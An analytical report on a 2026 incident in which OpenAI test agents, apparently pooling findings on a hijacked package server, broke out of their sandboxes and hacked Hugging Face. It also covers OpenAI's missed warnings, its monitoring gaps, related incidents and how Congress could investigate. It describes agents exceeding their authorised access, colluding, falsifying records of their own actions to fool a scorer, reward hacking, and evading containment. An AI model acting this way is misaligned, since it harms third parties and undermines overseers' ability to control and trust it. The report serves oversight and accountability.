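It also answers Greenblatt's question about collusion, though the collective was less formidable than one might expect from the numbers. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored each other's requests to pause. Wijk and colleagues found it hard to judge how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them, but they concluded that the group reached several results that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached even with far more time. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would be useful to others.

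The agents often noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The investigators describe one that refused to take part for that reason, and a few others that limited what they did. Their search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained falsified records of the agent's own actions. The falsifications they found were all small trials aimed at the automatic scorer rather than human staff, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

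Most of the agents seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, though OpenAI said in July that they did it to steal test solutions. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task without solving it. But they had read the benchmark's paper, which describes a second check for shortcuts, and they expected to fail that check. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in how the scoring worked and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It judged the scoring to be the main motive for about 60 and the solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI was not running the second check, so the agents could have received full marks without the attack.

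The incident as later reported was harder to prevent than the one the letter describes, because hundreds of agents, each in its own sandbox, pooled their findings through a shared service. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. If so, the letter's phrase "historic inflection point" is less of an exaggeration than it may have seemed in July.

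### How late OpenAI noticed

The signatories fault OpenAI for missing the activity for a week. By OpenAI's timestamps, eight days and seven hours passed between the first leak of secrets from Hugging Face's live systems and the July 19 alert. By then, the agents had had internet access for eleven and a half days. "A week" is accurate if counted from July 13, when Hugging Face ended the intrusion, to July 20, when OpenAI understood whose agents were responsible.

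Earlier warning signs make the delay look worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The earliest sign OpenAI describes came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. That was almost eight weeks before the alert that finally led to action.

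On June 27, a monitoring tool picked up suspicious network activity. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. They advised that the test could continue. A week later the server failed under the agents' traffic, and the staff who investigated found that someone had taken administrator control of it and created a user account. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity tests two days after finding the compromise. The agents were back on the internet within about a day.

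OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders responsible for the July response were unaware of the message board or its significance. The company concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and says it is still reviewing how its procedures shaped the response.

Branch's question about the gap before OpenAI noticed now has an answer. The company's alarms worked on June 27 and July 5, but staff treated each one as an ordinary security fault. OpenAI also had no automatic monitor on the agents' stated reasoning, which would have revealed their intentions. Besides better detection, the company needed a rule about what must happen after a detection and someone with the authority to stop a test.

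The letter gave OpenAI too much credit by saying that both companies had contained the incident. Hugging Face contained it on July 13, but OpenAI did nothing to contain it until July 19. Most of the leading agents had already stopped early on July 12, and the investigators could not establish why. They suspect that an outside process shut the agents down, but they found no sign that anyone at OpenAI did so in response to the attack. By July 13 the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says none of this affected its own customers' data.

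### OpenAI's part in causing it

The letter blames OpenAI's decisions, and OpenAI's report gives the signatories better evidence for this than they had at the time. The company had for some time used automatic monitors to read its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. It had focused this monitoring on employees' use of coding agents and had not extended the same monitoring to research tests like the one involved in the hack. OpenAI now says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

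That estimate somewhat overstates how well the new system works, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. Still, this is the most damaging fact in the report. The test's purpose gave OpenAI a reason to switch off its filters against hacking, but not to go without this monitoring, since reading the agents' reasoning would not have lowered their scores.

Several other decisions contributed. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In some training tasks, agents were rewarded after cheating. For example, one found a way to copy the hidden program it was supposed to recreate, and training reinforced this. OpenAI found that both this kind of probing and serious cases of unauthorised communication increased over one of the training runs behind the research model. Part of the training took place while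 agents had the earlier message board and unintended internet access. The report repeatedly describes behaviour that surprised OpenAI in July but that it had unknowingly rewarded in the spring.

This partly supports the letter's overstated claim about OpenAI's control over its models. Although OpenAI did not intend to produce agents that would hack another company, it chose the tasks and rewards and lacked the monitoring that would have shown what the models were learning from the rewards.

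The tests also pushed agents towards cheating. OpenAI says its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22 percent, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. OpenAI gave some agents far more computing effort than its public products allow, and those that worked longest were the most likely to join in. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's authors estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks, or at least 269, cannot be solved in the intended way. If they are right, OpenAI's models had produced correct answers to about 70 or more of these tasks, presumably by other routes that OpenAI's scoring did not check. A pass rate would then overstate the skill the test was meant to measure.

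Some of the causes lay outside OpenAI's control. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the package server's software, which another company makes, and in Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face users had left working credentials where anyone could find them, and a Modal Labs customer had put an application online without requiring a login. Even a careful developer might have failed to guard against any one of these problems, but they don't explain why OpenAI let the test continue after June 27 or resumed testing on July 7.

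Those two decisions also show where a law might have changed the outcome, which the letter did not. A statute requiring a developer to halt a test once its agents had escaped their limits, and to get an outsider's approval before restarting it, would have applied on June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A duty to report the July 5 compromise would also have informed an authority in time. But the law would have had to cover escapes that had not yet harmed anyone, and OpenAI's staff would have had to recognise what had happened.

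OpenAI also points out that its public products have further protections. In its trials after the incident, running the models with a public product's instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring about ordinary use of ChatGPT, but it doesn't help a company in Hugging Face's position, which is exposed to models that developers test without those protections.

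### Other incidents

The signatories said the hack was "not an isolated anomaly". OpenAI describes it as an outlier that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. OpenAI's own chronology fits the signatories' description better. On May 26, agents in unrelated research found six exposed tokens belonging to Hugging Face users and used them to create content on the company's site. OpenAI has found no link between that episode and the July attack, so two separate groups of its agents used the same company's platform without authorisation within seven weeks.

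On July 19, agents running on another model came across material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator rights. The model belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing for release, but its later training was different. This does not contradict OpenAI's statement that no model planned for release took part in exploiting Hugging Face, but it shows that the problem was not confined to one unusual prototype.

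The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on July 30 are stronger evidence, because they did not involve OpenAI's training or servers. OpenAI also said that incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular were separate from the July attack on Hugging Face, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post that tracks how the companies revised their statements. The institute is the British government's body for testing advanced models, and Irregular is a company that tests AI systems for security risks. If OpenAI is right, these incidents count as additional cases.

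Fortune reported in October, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, most of them from May or June. In June, one of its agents had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard of the breach only in September, Information Age reported in November in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An OpenAI agent had therefore already entered a government system when the signatories wrote that such things would happen again, but neither they nor the Australian government knew about it.

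The nineteen cases all occurred at one company within a few months, so they may share a handful of causes, such as the same training runs and the same leaky server, and fixing those could prevent many similar cases. The cases also vary in seriousness. Even so, the signatories were right that the hack was not isolated. Nothing in the record yet supports their further claim that the next incident may do irreversible harm, though OpenAI calls the hack a "warning shot" and expects many other developers' models to reach comparable abilities soon.

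The signatories chose a weaker precedent, and they seem to have got its name wrong. They refer to a "GTIG cyber campaign" that used Anthropic's models, but GTIG usually stands for the Google Threat Intelligence Group, a team that tracks hackers. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it labelled GTG-1002 and believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The signatories most likely merged the two names. According to Anthropic, the attackers used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, and the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work under their direction. The error does not affect the argument, but a congressional aide who looked up GTIG would have found the wrong organisation.

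### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI decided whom to invite, which days to examine and what data to provide. It could also edit the result and did not have to invite the investigators back. Representative Greg Casar of Texas complained of "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access, and Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. The criticism describes the terms fairly, but the investigators showed some independence. They identified the gap in the first transcripts, asked repeatedly for better data and eventually got it, and their account of the agents' motives differs from the one OpenAI gave in July.

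METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues did not want to discourage other developers from letting outsiders in after an accident. They acknowledge that these pressures affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also praise OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and call the exercise an excellent precedent. It probably is one for voluntary investigations, but it also shows their limit. An investigator who needs the company's goodwill to be invited again has a reason to choose words carefully that a regulator with a legal right of entry would not have.

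Researchers soon found new evidence outside the agreed boundaries, in posts by the agents on a German website that neither report names. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in September that researchers were uncovering more rogue activity. That month, Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about agents "hijacking public websites" to coordinate.

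Wijk and colleagues had already warned that some communication took place elsewhere, so the discovery does not refute them. They judged it a small minority of the communication relevant to the attack, and OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorised messages that passed through the package server. But that estimate excludes anything the agents posted on other companies' sites. OpenAI researchers had also told the investigators that the models had been improvising several kinds of message board since at least May, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6. Their figure of 1,200 agents is therefore a good count for one board over five days, but only a minimum for the whole episode.

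### What OpenAI can still withhold

The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) complained on September 2 that OpenAI had not released its logs. The most important logs are from outside the period the investigators covered. Only OpenAI has described how the behaviour arose in training in May and June, and how agents moved through its network between July 13 and July 19. Some of the earlier evidence may well survive, because OpenAI says it preserved the old package server's storage, although the agents' first message board disappeared when the company rebuilt the server.

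Other gaps are smaller but easy to define. Forlini noted that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents, and the investigators only summarise it. OpenAI's operating records should show why so many agents stopped at once on July 12. They should also show whether the research model had produced training data for other models, which the investigators had no mandate to examine. OpenAI's report also does not address the claim by Reuters' sources that staff had sometimes disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests.

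Even if Congress compelled disclosure, some questions would remain unanswered. Resets of the agents' machines erased an estimated 3 to 4 percent of the records of their activity. OpenAI copied the main message board on July 20, the day after agents gained enough control of the underlying machines to alter it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents altered the board, but cannot rule it out.

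Records of the agents' behaviour would reveal little about the people supervising them. OpenAI does not identify the team that noticed the message board in late May, or say whom it told. It also does not explain what information the on-call staff relied on when they let the test continue on June 27, or who approved the restart on July 7 and what they knew of the earlier sightings. On August 10, Casar asked OpenAI when it could have halted the incident. The company's timeline suggests that it could have done so in late May. Internal messages and sworn testimony could establish whether the team that saw the first signs reported them and a manager disregarded the warning, or whether the team told no one else.

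## How a congressional investigation works

Congress could demand the internal messages and sworn testimony that would answer these questions, but only some of its members can force anyone to provide them. The Constitution does not mention a power to investigate, but courts treat it as part of the power to make laws. The House and Senate have each delegated it to their committees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide for members and their staff, committees get most of their information informally, from briefings and voluntarily provided documents. If that fails, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents.

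### Who can ask and who can compel

Any member can write to a company, as Casar and Blumenthal did when they questioned OpenAI. A member acting alone cannot issue a subpoena, so the company can ignore the letter if it accepts some bad publicity. The main federal laws against misleading Congress protect official inquiries, such as those a committee authorises, so they might not cover a false answer to a member's own letter.

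A committee chair can often follow a letter with a subpoena. Most House chairs can issue one on their own authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026). The chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, for example, must first notify the ranking member, who leads the committee's minority party members, and should consult that member 72 hours ahead where practicable, but does not need their consent. Most Senate chairs need the ranking member's consent. The exceptions are the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee.

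A committee can also vote to issue a subpoena. Minority members can offer motions and amendments, but the majority party normally has more seats and wins if it votes together. Casar and Blumenthal are Democrats in a Congress that Republicans control, so they could question OpenAI but needed Republican support to compel an answer.

The minority has a few other tools. Senators can hold up unrelated business to bargain for an inquiry. A federal law also lets seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five of its Senate counterpart, request information from federal agencies. They could ask the Commerce Department what OpenAI had told it, but they could not use this law to request information from OpenAI. The courts have not settled whether members can enforce such a request.

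A committee can compel evidence only on the subjects its chamber has assigned to it. In *United States v. Rumely*, the Supreme Court sided with a witness who had defied a committee investigating lobbying, because the committee's authority covered direct approaches to Congress and the witness had only tried to influence public opinion. Since more than one committee could claim jurisdiction over the OpenAI incident, a careful chair would define the subject in writing at the start.

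### From the first request to a final report

An inquiry usually becomes more formal as it goes on, and the company has less freedom to refuse.

| Step | What the company or witness can refuse | What can follow a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Written request for documents or answers | All of it | Negotiation, publicity or a subpoena |
| Staff briefing | To attend, or to answer a question | The same |
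| Voluntary transcribed interview | To take part | A subpoena to testify |
| Subpoena for documents | Only what a valid legal objection covers | Prosecution for contempt, or a lawsuit |
| Subpoena for a deposition or hearing | Irrelevant questions, and answers that would incriminate the witness | The same, or a court order granting immunity |

A company can stay silent during the voluntary steps, but wilfully making a false statement in a committee's investigation is a crime even when the witness is not under oath, with a fine of up to $250,000 and up to five years in prison. The Congressional Research Service reads this law as covering interviews with staff as well as hearings. Corruptly concealing or destroying documents is a separate offence. The company can still choose what to show, as OpenAI at first did with the METR and Redwood investigators. A witness can also decline an invitation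 to a hearing, and Sam Altman has refused to testify in Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry.

A deposition is a sworn interview, usually held in private. In the current Congress, every standing House committee except the Rules Committee can take depositions, but only some Senate committees can. Under House rules, committee lawyers can question a witness without members present, and the majority and minority get equal time. A deposition would suit the OpenAI staff who let the test continue on June 27 better than a public hearing. They may know details that the chief executive does not, and they may speak more freely without cameras.

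In either setting, a witness can invoke the Fifth Amendment and decline to give self-incriminating testimony. Documents get much less protection, since incriminating contents alone do not bring a document under the privilege. A majority of the chamber, or two-thirds of the committee, can ask a court to order the witness to testify with immunity. Prosecutors then cannot use that testimony, or evidence derived from it, against the witness except in a case for perjury or contempt. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, so a committee would have to consider whether immunity might spoil a criminal case.

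When an investigation ends, the committee can publish a report. The House Oversight Committee's *119th Committee Rules* (2025) let members who disagree file their own views with it. The report does not legally bind the company. To impose new duties, both chambers of Congress must pass a bill, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Congress cannot convict OpenAI of a crime or award Hugging Face damages. It can refer evidence to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. Hugging Face would have to seek compensation from OpenAI directly or through the courts.

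### What happens if a company defies a subpoena

The recipient of a congressional subpoena generally cannot sue to block it. A company that objects has to refuse to comply and raise its objections when Congress tries to enforce the subpoena. Courts are more willing to hear an early challenge when a committee subpoenas a third party that holds the company's records. If a committee demanded OpenAI's records from CrowdStrike, for example, OpenAI might be able to sue to block the subpoena.

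Congress has three ways to enforce a subpoena:

1. **Criminal contempt.** The committee reports the refusal, the full chamber votes, and a federal prosecutor may take the case to a grand jury. Wilful refusal carries up to a year in prison and a fine. The Justice Department controls the prosecution, and a conviction does not necessarily produce the documents.
2. **A civil lawsuit.** A court can order the company to comply and hold it in contempt of court if it still refuses. A statute lets the Senate bring such cases. The House has no equivalent statute, but it has won cases without one.
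3. **Inherent contempt.** Either chamber can order its sergeant at arms to arrest a witness and hold that person until the witness cooperates. Neither chamber seems to have used this power since the 1930s.

A civil suit is the most likely way to get documents from an unwilling company, but it can take a long time. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed former White House counsel Donald McGahn in 2019 and interviewed him only in 2021, after a settlement. A suit against OpenAI would not involve a dispute with the executive branch, as that case did, but OpenAI could still appeal. A House chair who can issue a subpoena alone still needs the authority of the House to enforce it, so a chair facing a determined company would also need the leadership's support.

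Some witnesses want to be subpoenaed. If METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI stops them from sharing the fuller, private version of their report, a "friendly subpoena" could give them legal cover to hand it over.

### The legal limits

Each chamber of Congress can compel a private individual to testify when it needs the information to legislate. The Supreme Court held this in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), its main decision on the subject, which grew out of Teapot Dome, a bribery scandal over government oil leases. A Senate committee was investigating why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had failed to prosecute some of those involved, and it summoned his brother, a private citizen. A lower court ruled that the committee was really putting the attorney general on trial. The Supreme Court disagreed because Congress could pass laws about how the Justice Department was run, and the Court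 presumed that this was the committee's real aim.

The requirement that an investigation have a legislative purpose is easy to meet. A committee doesn't have to announce a bill first, and courts rarely examine its motives. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that Congress has no legitimate interest in AI testing, because members have already introduced bills on AI safety.

*Watkins v. United States* (1957) gives witnesses more protection. A court had convicted a labour organiser of contempt for refusing to tell the House Un-American Activities Committee about former associates. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the committee had not made clear how its questions related to the subject of the inquiry. Under this rule of pertinence, if a witness objects to a question as irrelevant, the committee must explain the connection. A question about who approved the restart of OpenAI's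 tests on July 7 would easily pass, but one about an executive's private life probably would not. The Court also ruled that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure".

The most recent of the three decisions, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Mazars USA, LLP* (2020), concerned subpoenas from three House committees for President Trump's financial records. The Court set a stricter test for subpoenas seeking a president's papers, but that test would not protect a company's ordinary business records. The Court also restated that Congress may not use any subpoena to enforce the law or to "try" someone for wrongdoing. The letter asks Congress to find out what happened and whether the law should change, a request that therefore has a stronger legal basis than a demand to punish OpenAI would have.

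OpenAI would probably fight hardest over trade secrets and legal advice. The Trade Secrets Act forbids federal officials to reveal confidential business information, but the Congressional Research Service finds no sign that Congress meant the law to apply to itself. Courts have also held that private parties cannot withhold documents from Congress by citing a law against public disclosure, because giving a document to Congress does not count as making it public. The two sides usually negotiate, and a committee can accept redactions or inspect documents under agreed conditions. The committee would then decide what to publish, and a House committee normally needs a majority vote to release confidential material it received in a closed session.

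Whether witnesses can withhold legal advice is less clear. Committees have long claimed that they can choose whether to respect attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer. In *Mazars*, however, the Court remarked that witnesses have "long been understood" to keep it. The remark is not binding, and the Congressional Research Service considers its meaning unclear. OpenAI could argue that the privilege covers some of CrowdStrike's findings because CrowdStrike was helping OpenAI's outside lawyers.

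### The Boeing 737 MAX inquiry

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how much work a full inquiry can take. The committee began in March 2019, within days of the second of two crashes that killed 346 people, and published its final report 18 months later. By its own count (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2020), it held five public hearings with more than 20 witnesses, wrote nearly two dozen letters and interviewed dozens of current and former employees of Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. It also obtained about 600,000 pages of documents and heard from other employees through a web link for whistleblowers. The committee's interim findings show that it had held all five hearings and received roughly the same number of pages by March 2020, but it needed another six months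 to finish.

The 245-page report blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA, as quoted in Fortune (2020). The FAA had delegated some of the plane's safety checks to employees of Boeing, which wanted the plane approved. The committee found that this created conflicts of interest and that the FAA had sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette attributes the report to the committee's Democratic majority, not to both parties.

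In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act as part of a large spending bill. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the agency more control over which company employees carry out delegated checks. The changes to delegation addressed a weakness that the committee had documented in detail, though two fatal crashes and a worldwide grounding might have led to some new law even without the inquiry.

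An AI inquiry would be harder. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX and kept records of its dealings with Boeing, so the committee could compare what Boeing told its regulator with what its employees told each other. No agency had to approve OpenAI's test, so investigators would have no such records. Aviation also has the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency with skilled accident investigators. The nearest equivalent in the OpenAI case was the METR and Redwood team, which worked at OpenAI's invitation, so a committee would need its own technical staff.

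Congress could also fix aviation safety by amending an existing system. For frontier AI, it would first have to decide who should regulate developers and what to require of them. The finding about delegated checks still applies, because a law that let AI developers employ their own inspectors would create much the same conflict of interest.

### What lapses on January 3, 2027

Each Congress lasts two years, and the current one ends on January 3, 2027. Bills that have not become law by then expire and must be reintroduced. House subpoenas also expire, according to the Justice Department's *Continuing Effect of a Congressional Subpoena Following the Adjournment of Congress* (1982), as do contempt citations on which the House has not voted. A committee in the new House can reissue the subpoena. It might also be able to sue over a company's earlier refusal to comply, but the court might only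 declare the refusal unlawful, without ordering the company to hand anything over.

Whether Senate subpoenas also lapse is more debatable. The Supreme Court has sometimes called the Senate a "continuing body", and the 1982 opinion suggests that a different rule might therefore apply. Another Justice Department opinion concludes that Senate subpoenas do lapse. Both opinions come from the executive branch, which often receives such subpoenas and has an interest in their lapsing.

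The House also has to renew any special powers it gave its committees for this Congress, including most committees' authority to take depositions. It can do so quickly. When it adopted its rules in January 2025, it continued the Judiciary Committee chair's subpoena and litigation powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*. House rules have allowed committees to file investigative reports after the final adjournment, so a committee that already has its evidence can still publish.

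The 737 MAX inquiry began in the third month of a Congress, ran for 18 months and led to a law before that Congress ended. The signatories wrote when Congress had just over five months left in its term. An inquiry on the same scale would have had to continue into the next Congress, possibly under a different chair, and OpenAI would have had good reason to negotiate slowly over every document until January.

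## What Congress has done since the letter

Between July 31 and mid-September, members of Congress wrote to OpenAI about the incident at least six times. One of those members, Republican senator Josh Hawley, opened an investigation and held a hearing. By early December there was no public sign that anyone in Congress had issued a subpoena, and no OpenAI executive appeared to have testified in public about the hack.

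| Date (2026) | Who wrote to OpenAI | What they wanted | Deadline | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 31 | Reps. Andy Ogles (R) and Delia Ramirez (D) | A briefing | As soon as possible | None known |
| August 10 | Rep. Greg Casar (D) and 28 other House members | The logs and answers to 23 questions | August 24 | A reply on August 31, without the logs |
| September 2 | Casar | The missing answers | September 15 | None known |
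| September 9 | Sen. Josh Hawley (R) | Answers to 16 questions, and documents | October 1 | A press statement |
| September 9 | Sen. Richard Blumenthal (D) | Answers to seven questions | September 24 | None known |
| September 10 | Sen. Chris Van Hollen (D) | Access to information for federal cybersecurity agencies | Immediately | A press statement |

### A bipartisan request for a briefing

The earliest of these requests was bipartisan. It came from Ogles of Tennessee, who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, and Ramirez of Illinois, its ranking member. They asked Altman for a briefing in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). They were concerned that the models had overcome controls meant to prevent this kind of activity, and that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and stop it in real time.

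Ogles and Ramirez also raised a problem that the coalition left out. Users can get round a model's safety guardrails, but the guardrails can also stop defenders from using the model to investigate an attack, as Hugging Face had found. A law that simply required stricter filters on every model would make it harder for the next company in Hugging Face's position to investigate.

Ogles and Ramirez wanted the briefing as soon as possible, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). They attached no list of questions and asked for no documents, and OpenAI was free to decline. There is no public record of whether the briefing took place. It may have been one of the "dozens of meetings" with members of Congress that the company mentioned in September, but a private briefing would not have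 informed the public.

Congress was away in August and could do little more. FedScoop reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for hearings "when Congress returns".

### Casar's 23 questions

Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 other House Democrats, including Ramirez, wrote to Altman on August 10. They asked OpenAI to release its logs of the incident to the public and to answer 23 numbered questions, many in several parts (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They also wrote that Congress must hold oversight hearings, conduct a full investigation and put federal guardrails in place. These demands, made within ten days of the coalition's letter, were much the same as the coalition's, but as members of the minority, the signatories could not make a committee act on them.

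The coalition wanted the investigation to cover "OpenAI's culpability". A committee that took up the idea would be wise to drop that phrase, since Congress has no power to put a company on trial.

Some of the questions asked for a basic timeline and the names of the models, and the reports of August 26 went a long way towards answering those. Others concerned decisions and records inside OpenAI:

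- Had anyone inside or outside the company warned that such an incident might happen, and what had OpenAI done about it?
- How often in the past year had an internally used model gone beyond its authorised limits, and how many of those events had OpenAI disclosed to a government body, an affected company or the public?
- What rules decided when staff had to tell the company's leaders or the authorities about an incident, and had staff followed them?
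- How many unknown software flaws had the models discovered, and had OpenAI reported each one to the software's makers and to the federal cybersecurity agency?
- How had OpenAI classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy for rating dangerous capabilities, and were the required safeguards in place before the test began?

The question about the framework grew out of an earlier dispute. According to Casar and the other members, OpenAI released a model in February 2026 that it had rated as high risk for cybersecurity, but left out some of the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework called for. They say OpenAI's reason was that the model could not act on its own over long periods, although the company had acknowledged that same month that it had no robust way to test for this ability. Five months later, agents running on other OpenAI models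 worked for days with nobody directing them.

The members also asked about Altman's statement, in a podcast published on July 28, that OpenAI had "paused training" after detecting the incident. They wanted to know whether this applied to every model or only to the prototype. OpenAI gave a partial answer in its August report. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its frontier models until it finished security work.

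### What OpenAI's reply left out

OpenAI replied on August 31, a week after the deadline. According to Casar (2026), who called the response insufficient, the company pointed the members to material that was already public, including its talk at the Black Hat conference, its own report, the METR and Redwood investigation, and technical reports from Hugging Face and from JFrog, which makes the package server that the agents had taken over. OpenAI did not release the logs.

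Casar wrote back on September 2, this time alone, and listed what was still missing:

- how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission during training or evaluation, which OpenAI touched on only in a footnote about "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026";
- the cases in which, according to Reuters, monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests;
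- how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, when, and who had decided;
- how often an internally used model had exceeded its limits in the past year, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed;
- whether OpenAI had shared information about the incident with law enforcement or any government agency;
- the exact prompt and the scoring incentives that OpenAI had given the agents;
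- whether OpenAI had identified every unauthorised action the models took, and how it could know;
- what had become of the credentials and data that the agents stole;
- whether OpenAI would commit to guardrails that guaranteed no recurrence, and whether it would keep pursuing AI that improves itself before it had them.

OpenAI's silence on whether something similar will happen again means little, because no developer could honestly guarantee that it won't. The yearly count of incidents matters much more, because it would show whether July was exceptional. OpenAI partly filled this gap by publishing 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, but the list may not be complete, and Casar had also asked whom the company told at the time. Hugging Face and its partners most urgently need to know what happened to the stolen credentials and data, because they have to judge what an outsider might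 still hold.

Casar asked for full answers by September 15, but none appears to have become public. OpenAI had little reason to say more, since Casar could not compel an answer and the company could say it had already published a long report.

### Two letters from one Senate subcommittee

On September 9, two members of the same Senate subcommittee wrote to Altman separately, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. The political mood had changed quickly in the previous two weeks. Researchers had found the agents' posts on a German website, and OpenAI had released a more powerful model, GPT-6 Astra. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

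Hawley, from Missouri, chairs the subcommittee, which is part of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. He wrote in the letter that he was opening an investigation "in light of new, disturbing evidence" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He asked 16 questions and requested a wide range of documents about the incident and OpenAI's internal policies, according to *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026). He also sought detailed internal communications and the reasoning behind the leaders' decisions (Kapko, 2026).

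Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" because the company had not taken more drastic action once its researchers knew that agents were misbehaving. As Stanciuc points out, the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which dates the first sighting of the message board to late May. OpenAI says that its staff did not understand the implications at the time. The internal messages matter because they could help show what staff knew and whom they told, and therefore whether they were reckless or merely slow.

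Hawley also accused OpenAI of redacting important details from its report and complained that the outside investigators had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it. Wijk and colleagues had admitted this limitation in their own report.

As a chair, Hawley had more leverage than Casar, Blumenthal or Van Hollen. But under usual Senate practice, he would have needed a committee vote or the consent of the ranking member, Andy Kim of New Jersey, to issue a subpoena. Kim wants binding rules for AI companies, so Hawley could probably have gotten his consent.

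The subcommittee's remit could have been a bigger obstacle, because a panel responsible for disasters, the capital and the census would not usually investigate AI testing. Hawley tied the inquiry to that remit by asking what would happen if agents hacked into critical infrastructure, banks or utilities. But he also extended the investigation to "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", citing Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. That broader scope could make it easier for OpenAI to argue that a particular demand fell outside the subcommittee's authority.

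OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans responded publicly that the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report", as quoted in ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Casar had received essentially the same answer.

The second letter came from Senator Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, writing individually. Blumenthal (2026) asked for a list of every case in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation, and quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while". He also seems to be the only member of Congress who has asked about OpenAI's board. He wanted to know when its safety committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

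Blumenthal's most damaging material concerned the German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left nearly 20,000 posts over several weeks. The agents used anonymity tools to hide their activity and may also have tried to impersonate the site's administrators. The researchers who found the posts suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June and had taken steps to cut off access. If so, some OpenAI staff knew before the attack on Hugging Face began that agents were misusing an outside website, and neither of the August reports mentions it.

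Two of the seven questions were about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had disclosed at the model's release that it was "less monitorable", and safety researchers had warned that changes in how it reasons could hinder investigations like the one by METR and Redwood. Blumenthal asked why the company had deployed such a model weeks after a monitoring failure. The question matters for any future inquiry because the agents' written reasoning was the main evidence about why they attacked Hugging Face.

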